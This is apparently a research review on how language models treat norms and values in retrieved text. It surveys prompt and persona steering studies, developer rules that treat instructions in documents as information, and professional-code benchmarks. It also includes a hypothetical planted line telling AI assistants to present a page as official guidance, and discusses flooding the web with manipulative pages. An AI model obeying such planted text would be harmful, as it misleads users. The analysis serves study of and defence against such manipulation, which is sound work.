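The study gave the models no documents, so it doesn't show how they would treat a retrieved page. It does suggest that a model could take in a page about changing attitudes but refuse to report its contents, which would look like a failure to update. However, post-training doesn't make such refusals inevitable. GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers on sensitive questions and refused them only slightly more often than benign ones. In CultureLens, post-trained models usually followed stated norms over what they had learned, although many of those norms were matters of etiquette, which there is little reason to target in safety training.

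### Telling a model to hold a different value

Other researchers have tried to change models' values by assigning a persona or using system prompts, which are standing instructions given before a conversation. Both methods give the model instructions rather than retrieved evidence. A prompt that tells a model to value power doesn't claim that power is good or that people have come to admire it, so the model's response isn't over-compliance with evidence or stubbornness about it. Such tests show how easily prompts can change the values a model expresses, which is related to how it would respond to retrieved text but not the same.

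An early attempt to change a model's values by prompt mostly failed. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DAILYDILEMMAS*, had GPT-4-turbo choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas and identified the values behind each choice. They took principles from OpenAI's published guidelines, such as protecting people's privacy, and found dilemmas in which the values behind a principle conflicted with others, such as transparency. They then added a system prompt favouring one side or the other. In the privacy dilemmas, GPT-4-turbo initially leaned slightly towards transparency, and both prompts moved it towards privacy.

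The model's choices did change, so this isn't simple resistance. Perhaps any instruction about values made it more cautious. But a few different choices could have reversed either result, because the initial score on privacy came from only 14 selections of relevant values, and the score on not trying to change people's minds came from five.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with ten models, 32 values and 500 prompts. They told each model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. Another model then ranked each answer among reference texts that expressed the value to different degrees, which gave a score from −10 to 10. They measured an instruction's effect as the change from the model's default score.

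Some values, including hedonism and most of the rights tested, were easy to strengthen but hard to weaken. Models' support for conformity hardly changed in either direction. Their support for security mostly fell, because it was already so strong that it had little room to rise.

Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to their defaults on benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature), even when told to strongly reject these values. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a lot on many values, including these two.

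Models may resist prompts that oppose values reinforced in training. This could explain why Claude kept expressing benevolence, since developers deliberately train models to be considerate. It explains hedonism poorly, because developers have little obvious reason to reinforce it. The differences between models are some evidence against the rival explanation that the resistance comes from pre-training, because developers pre-train on much of the same public text. But their data also differ in many ways, and some models may be less willing to play an unpleasant character.

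In another version of the test, Kim and colleagues replaced the description of the person with sample texts expressing the value at the desired strength. This is a little closer to giving the model a retrieved page. The same models were easiest to steer, but the largest shifts became smaller.

### Whether the default returns during a conversation

An instruction might work at first and then lose its effect. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User*, using three post-trained models in ten-turn conversations where another language model played the user. The conversations set universalism against power or self-direction against security. By default, all three models favoured universalism and self-direction.

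After each reply, a probe used the model's internal state to estimate how strongly the model was expressing each value. The researchers subtracted the score for the less favoured value from the score for the favoured one, so a positive result means that the default value scored higher.

When the assistant's instructions and the user's pressure pushed in opposite directions, the default value was ahead on average in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which side prevails, but the default would also stay ahead if the model didn't resist at all. If the default is +0.8 and the two sides shift it by +0.5 and −0.5, the shifts cancel and the result is still +0.8.

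Conversations in which both sides pushed against the default are more informative. The table shows how much the score changed from the first turn to the last. A positive number means the assistant moved back towards its default value.

| Value promoted | Model | User pressure only | With a system prompt | With reminders when the assistant drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Qwen3 14B | +0.39 | +0.41 | +0.13 |
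| Power | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +1.15 | +0.18 |
| Power | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.24 | +0.94 | +0.56 |
| Security | Qwen3 14B | −1.18 | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Security | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.09 | +1.25 | +1.04 |
| Security | Llama 3.1 70B | +0.03 | +0.89 | +0.92 |

With a system prompt, both Llama models moved a long way back towards their defaults, even though the user kept pushing them away from those defaults. In the conversations about power, Llama 3.1 8B was favouring universalism again by the seventh turn. Without a system prompt, the Llama models' scores changed little between the first and last turns, so the shift wasn't just how their conversations usually develop. Qwen didn't show the same pattern.

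The models may have returned towards universalism because that default persisted, or because the system prompt lost influence as the conversation grew longer. Reminders reduced the return in all three models, which suggests that the prompt's declining influence was part of the cause. They made little difference when the Llama models were told to promote security, so a persistent default is more plausible there.

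Liscio and colleagues also tried changing the models' internal activity directly. The models returned to their defaults less, but steering in some directions made the text collapse into repetition. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to promote security with the simpler version of the method lowered its coherence from about 93 out of 100 to 28.5.

The probe was only moderately accurate, and the researchers didn't check its scores on these conversations against human judgments. They also tested no base models, so even if the defaults did return, the study can't show whether they came from preference training or from the pretraining data.

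### Personas that worked

Personas change expressed values much more reliably than the experiment with GPT-4-turbo suggests. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for advice on dilemmas involving ten basic values. In one, a country plans a river project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems in the countries downstream. The model answered without a role, as a national strategist, or as an environmentalist.

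GPT-4o rated how much each answer resembled one from a person guided by a given value, on a scale from 1 to 6. If personas work, the rating S for a value should be highest when the persona supports it and lowest when the persona supports the competing value:

S(supporting) > S(no persona) > S(opposing)

This order held in 93 of 100 model-value combinations, and the two personas differed by an average of 2.46 points. The difference was largest for power, at 3.20 points, although models gave power a very low priority by default. A strong default therefore didn't stop most models from arguing against it.

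The count of 93 includes effects of very different sizes. A persona supporting power raised Gemini 3 Pro's rating for that value by 3.83 points over its answers without a persona, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 1.53, and both results count as following the expected order.

Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle. The chosen value became the top priority in all 20 cases, even when that value was power, which had ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and tenth for Qwen3-Max. The models were newer and the instructions blunter than in the GPT-4-turbo test, so it is hard to know which made the difference.

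A model that argues for a value in character does not necessarily accept it. In another test, the prompt reported a general claim by proponents or critics of a value and asked the model to analyse it. GPT-4o rated the model's attitude to the value from −2 to +2. Even when the prompt invited support for power, the average rating was −0.06. When the prompt reported criticism, the average was still +0.79 for universalism and +0.57 for self-direction, while ratings for six other values, including tradition and conformity, fell below zero in every model.

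Of these tests, this one is the most like a retrieved page, because its prompt reports what other people think. But the prompt left out the critics' arguments, so a model had little reason to turn against universalism. The researchers suggest that the resistance comes from strong norms in the training data, which fits either explanation.

Their comparison of Qwen2.5 32B before and after post-training bears on both explanations more directly. The base model already followed personas in broadly the expected order. It also kept a positive attitude to universalism and self-direction when the prompt reported criticism, so at least some of the protection existed before post-training. Post-training then changed its size:

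| Measure | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to universalism when the prompt reported criticism | +0.15 | +0.58 |
| Attitude to power when the prompt reported criticism | −0.67 | −1.35 |
| Change in universalism's priority under pressure | −1.87 | +0.07 |
| Change in power's priority under pressure | +2.97 | +0.77 |

The prompt applied pressure by describing an emergency and demanding an immediate choice between two values, with no compromise. The base model largely abandoned universalism, but the post-trained model didn't. This result favours the trained-against hypothesis but doesn't rule out its rival.

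The style of the pressure prompt may also explain the difference. It was written as an urgent update from a commander, and base models tend to continue a text in the same style. The model may have favoured power because that suited the military tone, even if its firmer values in other contexts were unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and it covers only one pair of models.

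### The comparison that is still missing

The trained-against hypothesis makes a specific prediction. Let R be the share of contradicting pages that a model rejects, when the pages about norms and facts are equally persuasive. Post-training should raise R more for norms than for facts:

R(post-trained, norms) − R(base, norms) > R(post-trained, facts) − R(base, facts)

A limited search found no experiment that tests this by giving base and post-trained versions of the same model retrieved updates about both norms and facts. The closest work it found covers only facts.

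*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and post-trained models from three families. When the context contained a brief false claim, the post-trained models followed it much less often than the base models did and relied more on memory. When a coherent passage supported the false claim, this difference nearly disappeared, and both versions followed the passage 88% to 100% of the time.

Post-training can make a model more resistant to brief claims even when they involve no moral or social norm. Suppose it raises the rejection rate from 20% to 50% for brief factual claims and from 30% to 60% for brief norm claims. The post-trained model rejects more norm claims than factual ones, and more than the base model did, but both rates rose by 30 points, so the result does not support the hypothesis that post-training adds extra resistance to norm claims. Tests that use long, coherent passages could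 hide a real difference, because models accept nearly all such passages.

Researchers would also need to test more than one kind of post-training. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares several training recipes applied to the same instruction-tuned model and finds that some increase reliance on the context much more than others. The recipes differed in data and budget as well as method, so the comparison doesn't identify which of these mattered. If some recipes make a model defer to documents and others make it rely on its training, the effects could cancel out in an average across models, even if each is large.

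## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do with norms found in retrieved text

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have each published a document on whose instructions their models should follow and how the models should handle moral questions.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec. The news site Infobae reported in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) that OpenAI released the latest edition on 29 October 2026 and reorganized it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is dated January 2026. Anthropic describes it in *Claude's new constitution* as a crucial part of training.

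Both companies warn that their models do not fully follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the October edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The documents are therefore evidence of what the developers want, but only weak evidence of what the models do.

### Who may instruct the model

OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command. Its own root-level rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. Below these are guidelines, which are defaults that context can override.

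In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI gives quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs, including retrieved pages, no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes nearly the same wording from the May 2024 edition. The rule probably still holds, because the blogger thezvi compared the newest edition with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The newest edition also lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk.

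A user can give a page authority, though, by telling the model to follow it. If she asks for a letter that follows the court's style guide, the model should follow the guide's directions.

Anthropic's rule is almost the same. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs aren't principals, so Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should consider that the email contains them, but act on what the user wants.

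Neither company gives a formula for judging whether a page is reliable. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to the evidence and support for it. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence, and to trust a channel of information no more than its security warrants. The rule about security helps against tampering, but an untampered page can still be wrong. A model could therefore follow either company's guidance and give the unsigned guide to court etiquette a likelihood ratio of 2 or of 8.

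### Refusing an instruction while using the evidence

One of OpenAI's new examples, which thezvi quotes, shows that a model should consider relevant facts in retrieved text even when the text has no authority to instruct it. A user asks GPT to order chicken pad thai, and the context includes an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants GPT to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It marks two other responses as bad: ordering without mentioning the allergy, and adding the note without asking.

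The same applies to "Madam". A model doesn't have to obey a guide that recommends "Judge", but the user asked what to call the judge, and the guide is evidence about that. A model that answered "Madam" on the grounds that web pages have no authority would be misapplying a rule about which instructions to follow to the question of what to believe.

Even the official notice has no authority over the model. Lord Burnett and Sir Keith Lindblom could tell people how to speak in court, but they aren't among the parties who may instruct ChatGPT or Claude. The model should still advise people to say "Judge", because the notice is strong evidence of what the courts now want.

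Suppose the unsigned guide contains a hidden line ordering AI assistants to present it as official guidance. The model should refuse and also trust the guide less, because someone trying to manipulate assistants might well have written the page whether or not the norm had changed. If that lowers the guide's likelihood ratio from 8 to 2, the probability of a change rises from 10% to only 18%, instead of 47%.

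The latest Model Spec may give GPT another reason to accept a well-supported update. Infobae reports that OpenAI added principles about following relevant social norms. The relevant norm for a hearing is presumably the one in force that day, so a model that kept its trained default after reading the notice would not be following it. However, OpenAI may have meant these principles for the model's own conduct rather than its advice to users.

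### Contested questions and fixed values

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains why it doesn't want to use its models to judge moral questions broadly. Accordingly, under the 2025 edition of the Spec, the model should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should openly call wrong.

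OpenAI also wants models to stay this objective unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. In another example that thezvi quotes, a user who once called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the preferred answer still gives both supporters' and critics' views. If a user's own politics don't count as a request for a slanted answer, a slanted article that turns up in a search surely doesn't either.

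Anthropic similarly asks Claude to give balanced information on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

Anthropic is more explicit about moral change. It wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, with calibrated uncertainty across different views, and notes that human moral traditions are still growing. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but it should keep a very strong default toward conventional behavior. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to torture, Claude should take that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

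Anthropic also sets a few hard constraints that retrieved text cannot change, including never helping to make biological weapons, and tells Claude to hold to them however compelling the argument against them seems. OpenAI's nearest equivalents are its root-level rules, which users, developers and retrieved text cannot override.

### Two harder pages

Suppose developers have trained a model to reject the caning of schoolchildren. A search returns a local newspaper article reporting that parents in one town now accept caning, and an essay arguing that caning is right because brief pain teaches children self-control.

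The article makes a descriptive norm claim. If a user asks what parents in the town think, both documents support telling her what the article reports, along with any doubts about its reliability. Refusing would be unhelpful to a parent choosing a school there. The model has to judge whether the reporter surveyed the town or spoke to only a few people.

If the user asks whether caning is wrong, the article matters much less, because approval in one town is weak evidence about the morality of hurting children. Neither document clearly settles how to classify the question. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model should call caning wrong if it classifies the practice as a violation of children's fundamental rights, but describe both sides if it sees a matter of reasonable disagreement. The article could affect that choice slightly, since it's a sign that some people disagree, but it provides little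 evidence about whether they are well informed.

The essay is different because it gives reasons. It claims that caning teaches self-control, which the model can check against studies of children who were and weren't caned. It also assumes that better self-control would justify the pain, a moral premise that such studies can't settle. Anthropic's approach to ethics requires Claude to consider the argument seriously, and OpenAI's rule on disputed questions supports doing the same if this question counts as disputed. A model that dismissed the essay only because web pages have no authority would again be treating evidence as an instruction.

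Finally, a teacher might share the essay and ask how to cane a pupil. Even if the model found the essay fairly persuasive, Anthropic's default of conventional behavior would count heavily against helping, because a child would be harmed if the essay were wrong. OpenAI's models would have to weigh the teacher's request against the value of minimizing harm. Neither document uses caning as an example, so the model would have to judge how serious the harm is and whether caning is legal where the teacher works.

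### The case for firm defaults

Anyone who wants to change a model's answers can write hundreds of pages for it to retrieve. Arguments in those pages add to the risk because the model may be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely clever one.

It can be reasonable for a model to distrust an argument that seems convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 arguments against settled moral norms is sound, and that a model is convinced by 80% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones. Out of 100,000 arguments, 80 of the 100 sound ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 unsound ones would convince the model, so only 1.6% of the arguments that convince it would be sound. This is roughly the logic behind Anthropic's advice to treat a shocking conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning.

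The best reply is that the 1.6% figure assumes 1 in 1,000 arguments is sound, and nobody knows the true share. If it is 1 in 20, the figure rises to about 46%. A model that had learned its morals only from text written in 1750 would have found slavery widely accepted, and many arguments against what it considered settled would have been right. A rule that protects good values from bad arguments would have led that model to reject those sound arguments just as reliably.

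I find this reply convincing about what a model believes and says, but less so about what it does. Readers can find any flaw in an argument that a model discusses fairly, but if the model acts on the argument, it may cause harm before anyone has checked it.

### The case for openness

A trained norm may be outdated, like "Madam", or suited to only some cultures. In CultureLens, the models' default advice fitted five English-speaking countries better than the others. If such a model sticks to its defaults, users elsewhere get worse advice even when a retrieved page correctly describes their custom.

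The developers don't claim to have got every value right. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it based on some of the disagreements.

That survey also suggests the best reply to the case for openness, which is that developers should correct bad norms, rather than models doing so while answering a question. A developer can consult many people and publish the change for others to criticize. When a retrieved page changes a model's answer, usually nobody outside that conversation notices.

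But waiting for a revised Spec or a new model is far too slow for most norms. OpenAI won't revise its Spec whenever a court changes a form of address, and a user with a hearing tomorrow can't wait for the next model. Waiting works better for prohibitions on serious harm, because there are fewer of them to maintain and delay usually does less harm than a mistake. The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a model can be open about what people now do and firm about what it will help with. It is harder to decide how a model should treat moral opinions.

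Researchers who test firmness have to decide which positions a model should keep. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which covers 60 models from 13 companies, the researchers say they set the norms themselves and stress that recording a model as having "held" or "folded" is not a verdict on it.

### Professional norms under contrary directions

*TenetBench* (2026) tests how firmly models hold to norms that someone else has written down. It contains 3,433 tasks, in Russian, in which a request conflicts with a clause of a professional code. Each task is paired with a harmless version, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The paper reports results for fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode.

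Most of these combinations treated a request to breach a code as ordinary work. They followed the codes most often when a clause protected confidential information, and least often when it dealt with conflicts of interest or procedure. Confidentiality is the duty closest to what general safety training covers, so post-training may have reinforced it more than the others.

The weaker models followed prohibitions twice as often as obligations. This is likely because a model can satisfy a prohibition by declining, whereas an obligation may require it to do something the user never mentioned, such as disclosing a conflict of interest.

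Turning on reasoning made two of the models less likely to follow the codes. They completed tasks they had otherwise refused, often with a warning. A warning shows the user that a norm exists, but the model still violates the norm if it then does what the clause forbids.

Individual verdicts deserve some caution. When the judge model found a breach of a prohibition, it cited a passage as evidence. The researchers could find that passage in the answer in 62.3% of cases under their stated rule, and in 93.7% under the most generous one.

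The results also don't show that models would abandon professional norms because of a retrieved page, since the contrary instructions came from the user, who has authority that a page lacks. OpenAI lets users override many defaults, and a clause in a professional code isn't automatically a root-level rule, so some of this compliance may be what the developer intended. A model could follow a user who asks it to ignore a conflict of interest and still disregard the same instruction on a website.
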